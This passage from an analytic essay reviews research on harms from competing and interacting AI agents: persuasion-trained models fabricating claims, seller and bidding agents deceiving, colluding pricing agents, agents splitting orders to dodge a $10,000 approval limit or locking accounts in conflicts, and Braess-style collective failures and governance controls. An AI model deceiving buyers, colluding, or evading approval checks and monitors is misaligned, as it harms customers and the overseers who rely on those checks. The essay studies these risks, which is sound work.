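| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
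| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten rows. In one sales example, the pitch written before training did not mention what a watch case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch praised its "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it promised soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned. A social media post about a bombing changed the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80.

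The two trained versions of Llama each won about 56% of sales against the untrained model. When they competed with each other, sales split 50.5% to 49.5%, so the advantage disappeared, as in the two-seller example.

The increases in harm are smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% is Llama's margin above an even split, in percentage points, after rejection fine-tuning. The 14.0% is a relative increase from the version trained with text feedback, whose rate of misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024.

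Even those three could be noise. GPT-4o ran each check three times, flagging 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained model's pitches and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's. These results give some support to a Language Log reader's complaint about the abstract's "spurious precision".

The increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media is much clearer, from about 17 posts to 49. But Llama's disinformation fell from about 80 posts to 57 while it got more likes, so a model could become more popular without posting more disinformation. The check counted a message as disinformation only if it contained a number that was not in the source, so it would miss a false statement without a number.

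El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%, relative to their starting levels, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The populism result is therefore the most consistent of the five, but its harm is also the most open to dispute.

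The gain in sales also appeared with human customers. In a test with 38 people, pitches from Llama trained with text feedback won 56.2% of 925 choices, almost the same share as in the simulation.

### Was competition the cause?

In El and Zou's training, both messages in each vote came from the same model, so no rival took part. A company without competitors would be doing much the same if it tested two versions of an advertisement and kept the more popular one. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* defines incentives as competitive when people can spend resources to improve their chances and one person's success makes the others less likely to succeed. By that definition, El and Zou's training was not competitive. Their tests were competitive, but the models had stopped learning by then.

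The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model optimises for the approval of an audience that can't check its claims. To find out what competition adds, researchers would need to vary the rival and the audience separately:

| | Audience sees only the messages | Audience can check the source |
|---|---|---|
| Model learns from votes on its own drafts | El and Zou's experiment | Shows how much harm comes from the lack of checking |
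| Two models learn by competing with each other | Shows how much harm rivalry adds | Shows whether rivalry rewards accuracy when buyers can check |

The models, the amount of training and the number of votes would have to be the same in all four conditions. Training should also run for several rounds, so that each competing model can respond to the other's latest messages. If misrepresentation rose just as much without a rival, competition would not be adding to it. Competition might even reduce misrepresentation when the audience can check claims, because an honest seller could then win customers from a dishonest one.

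### Later experiments with and without rivals

An unreliable audience is enough to encourage fabrication. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models as prosecutors in historical cases from London's Old Bailey. The model received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror, with no defence lawyer to answer it. The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. When the juror was hard to convince, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

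Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrications. Not all the fabrications were deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that the same invented claims were false.

Agents can also face pressure to meet a target rather than to beat a rival. In Sakib, Haque and colleagues' *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten language models chose which memes to post in online communities and earned points from simulated users. The agents had no competitors, but they chose harmful memes about 15 percentage points more often when the prompt made their survival depend on their score.

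The same ten models then played in a tournament where each could see the others' scores. The three that chose harmful memes least often took the top three places, and the two that chose them most often came last. The simulated platform removed harmful posts 30% of the time, which made them a losing choice on average. Competition favoured the less harmful models because of this penalty, and would favour harmful ones in a market that rewarded harm.

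The average rate of harmful choices was 43% for agents acting alone, 58% for agents acting alone under survival pressure, and 46% for agents facing rivals in the tournament. Rivalry seems to have mattered less than the threat of elimination, but the comparison is rough because the tournament differed from the solo runs in other ways too.

The effect of rivals is clearer in *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which comes closest to the two-seller example with real goods. Ten seller agents advertised software tools for collecting data from Amazon, and buyer agents chose a tool from its description alone. Tang and colleagues had already run every tool to find out which questions it could answer. They gave the sellers one objective, to be selected more often in the next round. The sellers could read each other's descriptions and see how often buyers had chosen each tool.

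Sellers running on each of five models added claims to their tool descriptions about data that the tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild, and buyers still found tools that worked. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the final descriptions contained an average of 4.7 claims that contradicted the seller's own evidence. These sellers also copied the wording of their most successful competitors until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and chose by position in the list. Buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. The copying, at least, depended on having rivals.

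Letting rival agents challenge each other's claims did little to reduce deception in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026). Agents bid for contracts, either with a single proposal or in a debate where they could challenge each other. Without any instruction about deception, they made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions with single proposals and 80–92% of sessions with debates. The debates may have helped so little because the client could not see the bidders' real abilities in either setting.

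Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses. About 12.6% of 2,583 emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. An agent that had recently received such an email from a competitor had 65% higher odds of sending one back, which suggests a feedback loop as well as a bad incentive. They also compared how the models performed alone and among rivals, but only on outcomes such as profit and survival, so their results can't show whether the same models would have been more honest without competitors.

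### Research groups selected for publications

Competition can also degrade behaviour through selection, even if nobody responds to the incentive. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, modelled 100 research groups that never cheat and never deliberately change their methods. The groups differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false positives. In each step of the simulation, an old group closes and a new one inherits the methods of a successful group, with small random changes. Success depends on publications, and journals accept new findings only if they are positive.

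A group with effort e starts a new study in a given step with probability h. It detects a true effect with probability W and mistakes a false one for true with probability α:

$$h = 1 - 0.2\log_{10} e \qquad \alpha = \frac{W}{1+(1-W)e}$$

Smaldino and McElreath assume that one hypothesis in ten is true. With W fixed at 0.8, the formulas give the following output per 100 steps:

| Effort | False positive rate | Papers published | True findings | Share of papers that are false |
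|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 88% |

Groups that take less care publish more, so more of the new groups inherit their methods. In the simulations, effort falls towards its minimum and most published findings end up false. If new groups copied a random group instead of a successful one, small changes in the methods they inherit would raise effort as often as lower it. The decline therefore comes from judging groups by how much they publish, which is a poor measure, when places are limited.

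Even with every false paper removed from the count, a group with an effort of 15 would have 6.1 papers to the careful group's 5.0, because it runs more studies and, in this model, carelessness doesn't make it miss true effects. If someone could identify every false finding, deducting a further fifth of a paper for each one would put the careful group ahead on average.

Replication studies identify only some careless research groups. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, even when half of all studies were replications and the penalty for a failed one was 100 times the value of a new paper, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. A few careless groups always escaped detection, and these published the most and had the most successors.

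In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023), Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues rebuilt the model independently and got the same results, except for a brief period in which groups carried out many more replications. A coding error in the original had hidden this period. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged the error in a 2023 correction, and it does not change their conclusions.

The real-world evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it. Across 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011, the average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, with no sign of improvement despite decades of complaints. Other causes, such as the cost of larger studies, could also have kept that chance low.

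### Creators competing for clicks

Online platforms select content in a similar way when they recommend whatever gets the most engagement. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) analyses a game in which creators can attract users by improving their content or by using tricks such as clickbait. In equilibrium, content with more tricks tends to be of higher quality, and the paper finds the same pattern in Twitter data. A plausible reason is that users tolerate an irritating headline only if the content is worthwhile.

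If a platform makes clickbait harder to produce, the average quality of what users consume can fall, perhaps because creators no longer need to offset the irritation clickbait causes with better content. Users can even be worse off than if the platform recommended content at random.

Recommending content by engagement can also hurt the platform. In the model, recommending by quality produces more engagement, because creators adapt to whatever the platform rewards.

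## Whether any designer made a mistake

In several of the earlier cases, somebody could have chosen a better rule. A bookseller could have capped its price, and a mutual fund could have limited how fast it sold. But agents can do harm together even if each one is correctly specified, meaning that it competently pursues exactly what its owner wants. A traffic puzzle from 1968 proves this, although the proof depends on what counts as a correct objective.

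### Russell's remark and its context

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible*, put the objection most bluntly when he described specification gaming as "errors in specifying the objective, period". Manheim quotes this and warns against concluding that such failures are avoidable, arguing that they will get worse as more complex systems interact.

The remark that Manheim references is a comment Russell left in 2018 on Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples, which Manheim cites for the single-agent case. Russell was not writing about groups of agents. One program on the list was supposed to sort data but returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. Another deleted the file containing the output it was supposed to match. Russell's remark is hard to dispute in cases like these, where one designer wrote one objective and a better objective would have ruled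 out the trick.

The remark doesn't cover every case, even with a single agent. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that learn the wrong goal from the right reward. For example, designers might reward a delivery robot for reaching the correct door but train it only in buildings where that door is green. The robot may then learn to look for green doors, even though the reward was correct.

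Russell may not believe that getting each agent right is enough. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch reports from conversations with Russell that he sees learning human preferences as a problem for the aggregate behaviour of a technological society.

### Braess's paradox

Every morning, 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city by one of two routes. The northern route starts with a narrow road that takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it, and ends with a motorway that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. If one route were busier, some of its drivers would switch, so the drivers split evenly. With 2,000 drivers on each route, the journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

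The city then opens a free link between the midpoints of the two routes. The link takes no time to cross and lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid both motorways.

| Route | Journey if everyone else keeps to the old routes | Journey if everyone else uses the link |
|---|---|---|
| Northern or southern | 65 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Both narrow roads, by the link | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |

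Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, compared with 45 on the motorway. The narrow road is therefore the better choice at each stage, whatever the other drivers do. Everyone takes both narrow roads, and the journey now takes 80 minutes. A driver who goes back to an old route needs 85, so nobody gains by switching.

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described this paradox in 1968. Suppose the drivers are self-driving cars, each instructed to get its passenger to the city as soon as possible, which is what the passenger wants. Misjudging the traffic can't be the problem either, because the best choice is the same in any traffic. Even so, every passenger arrives 15 minutes later than before the link opened. This proves the strong claim, at least if a correct objective is one that matches what the owner wants.

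Manheim attributes all five failure modes to agents whose models do not fully account for other agents' behaviour. But here, a perfect model of the other cars would not shorten any driver's trip.

The link can shorten the average journey if only some drivers use it. The first driver to take it saves 25 minutes and delays 2,000 others by 0.01 minutes each, which is 20 minutes in total. As the narrow roads fill up, each new user saves less time and delays the others more. The saving and the total delay are equal, at 22.5 minutes, when 500 drivers use the link. The average journey would then take 64.7 minutes, about 19 seconds less than without the link. The last of the 4,000 drivers to switch saves 5 minutes and delays the others by a total of 40 minutes.

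### How much selfish routing can cost

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when its members each do what is best for themselves. For traffic, it is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total possible. In the example, it is 80 ÷ 64.7, or about 1.24.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that when drivers each choose their own fastest route, their average journey time is at most 4/3 of the lowest average possible on the same roads. This limit holds for any road network if delays rise linearly with traffic and each driver is a tiny part of the traffic. If the motorways in the example took 40 minutes instead of 45, the link would lengthen the journey from 60 minutes to 80, a ratio of exactly 4/3.

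A short proof needs only the idea that drivers in equilibrium are already on their quickest routes. Let a road with x drivers take ax + b minutes, where a and b are not negative and can differ between roads. Let f be the number of drivers on a road in equilibrium, and g the number in the best arrangement. If every road's delay stayed fixed at its equilibrium value, moving drivers around could not reduce the total time, so

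$$\sum f(af+b) \;\le\; \sum g(af+b) \;=\; \sum g(ag+b) + \sum a\,g(f-g)$$

where each sum runs over all the roads. The left side is the total time in equilibrium, and the first sum after the equals sign is the best possible total. In the last sum, g and f − g add up to f, so their product is at most f²/4. The last sum is therefore at most a quarter of the equilibrium total. If the equilibrium total is at most the best total plus a quarter of itself, it is at most 4/3 of the best total.

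The bound depends on delays rising gradually as traffic increases. Suppose drivers can choose between a long road that always takes an hour and a short one that takes x¹⁰ hours when a fraction x of them use it. The short road never takes more than an hour, so everyone uses it and the trip takes an hour. If 21% of drivers took the long road instead, the average would be 17 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the exponent increases. A market that suddenly runs out of buyers, or a fishery that collapses below a certain stock, resembles this example more than one in which delays rise gradually.

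### Should the cars have cared about other drivers?

One could object that the cars' objective was wrong after all, because it left out the delay each car causes for the others. If every car minimised the total travel time, 500 would use the link and the average journey would take 64.7 minutes.

Minimising total travel time is a good objective if all the cars share it, but a poor choice for any one designer. If a single car adopts it while the others stay selfish, that car returns to one of the old routes. Its passenger's journey goes from 80 minutes to 85, and everyone else saves 0.01 minutes. If a quarter of the cars adopt it and split between the old routes, their journeys take 80 minutes and those of the selfish cars take 70, a difference that car buyers would notice.

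The objector could also define a correct objective as one that leads to good results in combination with all the other agents. Every collective harm would then involve a wrong objective, but only by definition. A car's objective could also go from correct to incorrect because the other cars on the road changed, without any change to its own software.

It is more useful to say the mistake was in the road network. The city could close the link, returning the journey to 65 minutes. It could also charge a toll on each narrow road worth 22.5 minutes of a driver's time. Counting the tolls as time, all three routes would then take 90 minutes when 500 drivers used the link, so cars that each chose the best route for their own driver would settle on the arrangement with the lowest average travel time. The tolls would cost each driver the equivalent of 25 minutes on average, so drivers would be better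 off only if the city returned the money, for example through lower taxes.

### Four places where a fault may lie

Asking whether "the objective" was wrong runs together four different faults, which self-driving cars can illustrate.

| Place of the fault | Example | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | The car relies on old traffic data and chooses a slower route | The car's maker |
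| The objective, as the owner sees it | The car minimises distance, but the passenger wants to arrive early | The maker or the owner |
| Costs left to outsiders | The car saves two minutes by driving fast past a school | Usually a regulator |
| The rules of the shared system | A free link draws every car onto the same two roads | Whoever runs the roads |

The robot looking for green doors belongs in the second row because the goal it pursues affects its owner, whatever reward its designers specified. The energy agents' apparent impatience could belong in either of the first two rows because nobody specified how much weight they should give the future.

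The last two rows both involve externalities, but different people bear them. The delayed drivers all own cars and would all gain from a better rule, so they have a reason to support one. The children at the school own none of the cars, and the owners can be satisfied while the danger continues.

One way to look for the fault is to correct one agent so that it reasons well and serves its owner, leave the other agents unchanged, and see whether the harm disappears.

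A fault in one program was enough to explain the harm in the case of the two booksellers. If bordeebook's program had withdrawn the listing once the price became absurd, the spiral would have stopped without any change to profnath's program, and bordeebook's owner would have lost nothing. None of the 4,000 cars needs correcting by its owner's standard, and neither does a pricing program that keeps prices near the monopoly level at the buyers' expense.

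More than one agent can get a positive answer. In Manheim's threshold model, any one of the five agents could prevent the collapse by cutting back far enough. A faulty agent can also get a negative answer. If two cars with broken brakes each block the only bridge, repairing one of them doesn't clear it. If every agent gets a negative answer, the next step is to correct all of them at once. If the harm remains, as it does for the drivers in the earlier example, its source is the rules or the losses that the agents' owners don't bear.

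In practice, the other agents rarely stay unchanged, because they respond to the corrected one. Investigators would often need a simulation to apply the test, and the result would be only as reliable as the simulated agents.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formalizes part of this distinction. In a delegation game, each person, or principal, has one agent that acts for them. Every combination of the agents' actions has two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals. Things can go wrong because an agent doesn't serve its principal (a control problem) or because the agents work badly together (a cooperation problem).

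In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn, worth 6, and a beachfront road, worth 2. Congestion reduces that value for each car by 3 if both take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the beachfront road.

| | Second car takes autobahn | Second car takes beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes autobahn | 3 and 3 | 6 and 2 |
| First car takes beachfront | 2 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

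Suppose the passengers value the outcomes exactly as the cars do. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and the average payoff is 3. If they took different roads, it would be 4.

Sourbut and colleagues split control and cooperation into two measures each, all running from 0 to 1. The values below are for this example, calculated with the version of the measures used in their experiments.

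| Measure | What it captures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | Whether the car has the same preferences as its passenger | 1 |
| Individual capability | How close the car comes to its best reply to the other car | 1 |
| Collective alignment | How similar the cars' preferences are to each other | 0.35 |
| Collective capability | How much the cars gain by cooperating, compared with the worst equilibrium | 0 |

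If the cars took turns on the autobahn, or tossed a coin that both could see, each would average 4. Collective capability would rise from 0 to 1, and the other measures of the original game would stay the same. If instead the first passenger had wanted the sea view all along, the first car's individual alignment would be below 1, and teaching the cars to take turns would not fully solve the problem.

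Sourbut and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the principals can lose. It is simplest when every agent has the same payoffs as its principal:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; (w_0 - w_\varepsilon) + (1 - \text{CC})(w_\star - w_0)$$

Here w⋆ is the best possible average payoff, w₀ is the average payoff in the worst equilibrium, w_ε is the worst average payoff that agents with the given individual capability could get, and CC is collective capability. The first bracket is the loss from individual mistakes, and the rest is the loss from failing to cooperate. For the two cars, the limit is 0 + 1 × (4 − 3) = 1, which equals their actual loss.

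In other games, perfect control of the agents guarantees almost nothing about how good the outcome is. Suppose two agents each get 100 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, it gets 101 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 1 instead of 100. That loss is 98% of the range between the best and worst payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this share can be arbitrarily close to 100%, even in a game with a single equilibrium and perfectly controlled agents.

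Similar preferences don't prevent this either. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other gets 2 less. The players almost agree about which outcomes are good, since both want high numbers. But each gains by naming one less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues prove that there are games in which collective alignment approaches 1 while almost all the possible welfare is lost.

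They also show that in some games, perfectly rational agents would achieve the ideal outcome, but agents that each fall slightly short of their best reply can end up close to the worst one. Someone checking those agents one at a time might reasonably call every error negligible.

The fault in Braess's paradox is clear under the framework, since the cars score 1 on both measures of control and 0 on collective capability. The framework is less helpful for deciding what to repair. Sourbut and colleagues deliberately leave open how agents cooperate, so a low score could call for better communication between the cars or for a toll. The measures also count only principals. Two pricing programs that both charge the monopoly price would get the highest possible score for collective capability, because their customers are not part of the game. An analyst could add the customers as principals, but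 the current model requires each principal to have an agent.

The measures are also hard to estimate from behaviour. In simulations with randomly generated games, Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to infer than capability. Observing agents only as a group does not show how well they would do alone, or vice versa. A company that tests each agent separately and a regulator that sees only the market would each lack half the necessary data.

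### Critch's process that any agent can run

If the city replaced any or all of the drivers in Braess's paradox with others who wanted to arrive early, the journey would still take 80 minutes. Critch thinks that some threats to human survival arise in a similar way, through robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps.

His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can take the lead without changing the destination. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be an easier way to keep one person away from the restaurant than persuading that person alone. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, explains that "agent-agnostic" refers to outcomes better explained by roles, such as producer and consumer, than by the particular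 firms filling them.

The main story in Critch's post describes a "production web", in which companies automate their management because they would otherwise fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, too fast for boards and regulators to follow, and they sell people plenty of cheap goods. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. In a second version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, the banks automate too, whereas in the first the companies bypass them. All three versions end the same way, because competitors replace any company that holds back.

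Critch draws two lessons. One is to give every agent strong preferences against harming humanity. The other is to reduce competitive pressure and create more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary, but is concerned that technical researchers who worry about human extinction have neglected the second.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the agents in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. He argued that an AI that really served a company's shareholders would have no reason to let them run out of food and water. It could explain the danger to the board and help look for an agreement with other companies. Christiano expects the coordination problems among reasonably well-aligned AI systems to be much like those among people. He thinks better alignment between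 each agent and its owner would basically resolve these stories.

Critch answered that boards might knowingly accept worse alignment. At first the automated chief executive checks its decisions with the board. These checks slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to skip them, and competitors' boards do the same. Each board wishes the others would stop, but can't risk slowing down alone. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its board content while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment.

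They also disagreed about how much is lost by holding back. Christiano compared an investor who saves 95% of their income with a world that saves 99% on average. He estimated that the investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the fall is closer to a third.) On this view, people can spend something on their own welfare and still keep up. Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but he expected companies that ignored human values to gain a larger advantage early on, before anyone had agreed on limits.

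### Which of them is right?

Christiano has the better argument about the production web. In the story, training for productive business practices gives the companies opaque true objectives that turn out to be incompatible with human survival. Many of the agents therefore have faulty objectives, so the story can't establish the strong claim. The story also assumes that businesses almost always make the most efficient change available. A largely admiring review of the post objects that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel.

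Critch's general point still holds, because Braess's paradox can occur without a misaligned agent. Correcting the cars, individually or all together, does not help the passengers as long as the link stays free and open.

Christiano's reply also works well for those drivers. A well-aligned car could tell its passenger that closing the link would save everyone 15 minutes, and all 4,000 passengers would have a reason to vote for the closure. A promise to keep to the old routes would be weaker, because a car that broke it would arrive 25 minutes earlier. Well-aligned agents can therefore help their owners get the rules changed, which is the kind of intervention Critch wants. He and Christiano would then disagree mostly about how often the owners will succeed.

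Whether agents can prevent collective harm depends partly on how much time they have. Passengers can debate a road closure for months, but the E-mini's last price drop before the 2010 trading halt took milliseconds. Agents can agree on a circuit breaker beforehand, but only if somebody foresees the danger and has the authority to impose the breaker. The fishery experiments with language models give Christiano's view only partial support, because talking reduced overuse but often wasn't enough without binding laws.

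The agents also have to stay aligned while they deal with others. Akbir argues in *Why multi-agent safety is important* that this may be difficult for systems that keep learning after their release. Suppose an agent that almost shares its owner's values meets a competitor that produces more energy by damaging the environment. The agent may mistake the competitor for an expert and copy it, and each such step can make the next one look acceptable. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it identifies a weakness in the reply, because checking an agent's alignment before release would not be enough.

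Agents that help their owners coordinate may do so at other people's expense. The selling agents in Anthropic's pricing game were following their instructions when they agreed on minimum prices. Aligning them better with their owners would not have helped the buyers, who would have needed a say in the rules or a regulator acting for them.

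## A 2026 framework for agents that belong to different organisations

Changing the rules of a shared system requires authority over it. A company has authority over its own agents, but not over those of its customers and competitors. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts the available controls by who can use them.

Reid and colleagues work at Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research organisation. They reviewed existing research and talked to companies, including online marketplaces, insurers and startups, but they do not prescribe specific controls or recommend policies. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded their report and published it in August 2026 under the name of its AI Safety Institute. The report is not government policy, and the department does not guarantee its accuracy or commit to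 any action.

### Three tiers

The tiers depend on the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. An insurer might have one agent that sorts claims and another that assesses them, and the insurer can inspect, change or switch off either.

In federated governance, several organisations run agents under common rules that they have agreed among themselves or accepted from a marketplace. Competing sellers' pricing agents on Amazon are an example. Reid and colleagues compare this tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators but is routine because both follow the same international framework.

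In open environments, no authority covers both sides, as when a personal agent deals with an unfamiliar company's customer-service system on the open web. Reid and colleagues argue that the safest policy there is to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile.

An organisation can change tiers without noticing. If the insurer designed its claims agents for human customers, and one customer sends an agent instead, the insurer no longer controls every agent in the system.

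### Shopping agents that all switch at once

Reid and colleagues describe a market, such as energy retail, with a few sellers and many shopping agents. One seller cuts its price slightly and many agents switch to it. The surge in demand leads that seller to raise its price, so the agents move to the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. After the first cut, the agents are responding to price rises that their own switching caused.

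An invented example shows how far prices could swing. Two energy retailers, A and B, share 1,000 customers, each of whom has a shopping agent. A retailer with n customers charges each of them 100 + 0.04 × (n − 500) dollars a month. The price rises with n because the retailer has to buy extra power at short notice. Every month the agents move their customers to whichever retailer was cheaper. The retailers then reset their prices, and the customers pay the new ones.

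| Month | Customers at A | Customers at B | A's new price | B's new price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | $99 (a $1 discount) | $100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | $120 | $80 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,000 | $80 | $120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | $120 | $80 |

Every agent picks the lower advertised price, yet every customer pays $120. A customer who never switched would pay $80 and $120 in alternate months, or $100 on average. Correlated action starts the price swings, and mutual response between agents and retailers keeps them going.

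Now suppose that only a randomly chosen share r of the agents reviews prices each month. The difference between the two prices then settles at

$$\text{price gap} = 40 \times \frac{r}{2-r}$$

The gap is $40 if all the agents review prices every month, $13.33 if half of them do, and $2.11 if a tenth do.

Reid and colleagues propose a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction, and market-wide monitoring that can trigger pauses or limits. The delay might achieve little on its own. If every switch takes an extra month, all 1,000 customers still arrive together and prices still swing by $40, though half as often. A delay helps if somebody uses the time, for example if the retailers can buy power more cheaply with a month's notice. Spreading the reviews over different dates deals with the crowding directly, as staged trading did for the investment advisers.

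The remedies for the swings depend on the tier. If one company owned all the agents, and they were choosing between two of its own data centres, it could assign them different review dates. A marketplace can't reprogram its customers' agents, but it can cap the number of switches per month. With a cap of 50, the price gap would reach $4 and then close.

In an open market, agents sign up on the retailers' own websites and nobody sees the total number of sign-ups. Each retailer can still limit how many new customers it accepts, but this works only if both do it. If only A did, all of A's customers could still leave for B at once.

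### Who has to act, and what they need to know

| Control | In the shopping example | Who must act | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention inside an agent | Review prices on a random date | The agent's owner or supplier | How other agents are likely to behave |
| Limit at the point of interaction | Cap the number of switches | The marketplace, or each retailer | The number of requests coming in |
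| Monitoring of the whole system | Count switches across all retailers | An operator with access to everyone's data | All transactions, and who owns each agent |
| Recovery | Pause switching and cancel recent contracts | The marketplace, or all parties to the contracts | Who agreed to what, and when |

Prevention inside an agent is the only one of these that an owner can always carry out alone. In the shopping example it also benefits the owner, because a customer who ignores the price swings saves $20 a month on average. But using less of a shared resource often costs the owner money, so Reid and colleagues want the shared rules to impose quotas or similar limits.

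Limits at the point of interaction need the least information, since a retailer that caps sign-ups only has to count its own sign-ups. But a cap also turns away customers who had good reasons to switch.

Monitoring the whole system needs the most information. Participants have to hand over commercially sensitive data, and the operator has to know which agents share an owner, because otherwise one company could pass for hundreds. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. For shared resources, Reid and colleagues also want to keep the thresholds that trigger a halt secret so that agents can't game them, but then participants can't plan around a threshold or check whether it is sensible.

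Monitoring is least convincing where it relies on the owners' cooperation. In one example from Reid and colleagues, sellers' agents keep prices high without communicating. Monitoring the agents' written reasoning reveals this, and the owners report it and withdraw their agents, as the rules require, even though they profit from the high prices. As a fallback, the marketplace looks for matching price rises in its own data. This check doesn't need the owners' cooperation, but it would also flag sellers whose costs rise together.

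Recovery is harder between organisations than within one. A company can restore its own files from a backup, but it can't recall data that another company has received or goods that a supplier has shipped. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest cooling-off periods before transactions become final, and dispute procedures that everyone accepts in advance.

It may also be impossible to say who caused the harm. Complete records of the shopping example would show 1,000 agents each correctly choosing the lower price. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and conclude that such a harm can be attributed only to the participants as a group. They propose deciding who is accountable for what before anything goes wrong.

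### What testing one agent misses

A year earlier, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) had covered agents within one organisation. Its hypothetical example is a retailer with two agents.

A retailer has one agent to keep products in stock and another to keep money from being tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders three months' supply. The cash agent delays the orders, so the stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and has random shortages and surpluses, while both agents meet their targets. If the retailer had tested the stock agent alone, the agent would have had no delays to get around.

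Real models have had similar conflicts. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's group experiments, describes "turf wars" in which agents locked accounts and shut down processes before identifying the source of the conflict.

A group simulation runs all the agents together for many rounds in a virtual environment, with the prompts, tools and safeguards they will have when deployed. Running them this way matters because an agent's behaviour depends on earlier events, including other agents' actions. Testers can cut a communication link, add a faulty agent, or increase the number of agents until the behaviour changes. In the energy market, ten shopping agents among 990 customers who never switch would produce a price gap of 40 cents, which nobody would investigate, while 1,000 agents would produce a gap of $40.

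*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Earlier, when Anthropic put about 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, a problem that running a single agent would not have revealed. For the larger team, Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual machine and gave the team a shared database for claiming tasks and recording finished work. In earlier attempts, agents had lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

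The safeguards covered several of the places to intervene. The agents had no internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions afterwards. But this was singular governance at its simplest, because Anthropic had chosen every agent and given them all the same goal. Separate machines also removed the shared resource that the agents had been using up, but a marketplace can't give each buyer a separate market.

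### What a simulation leaves out

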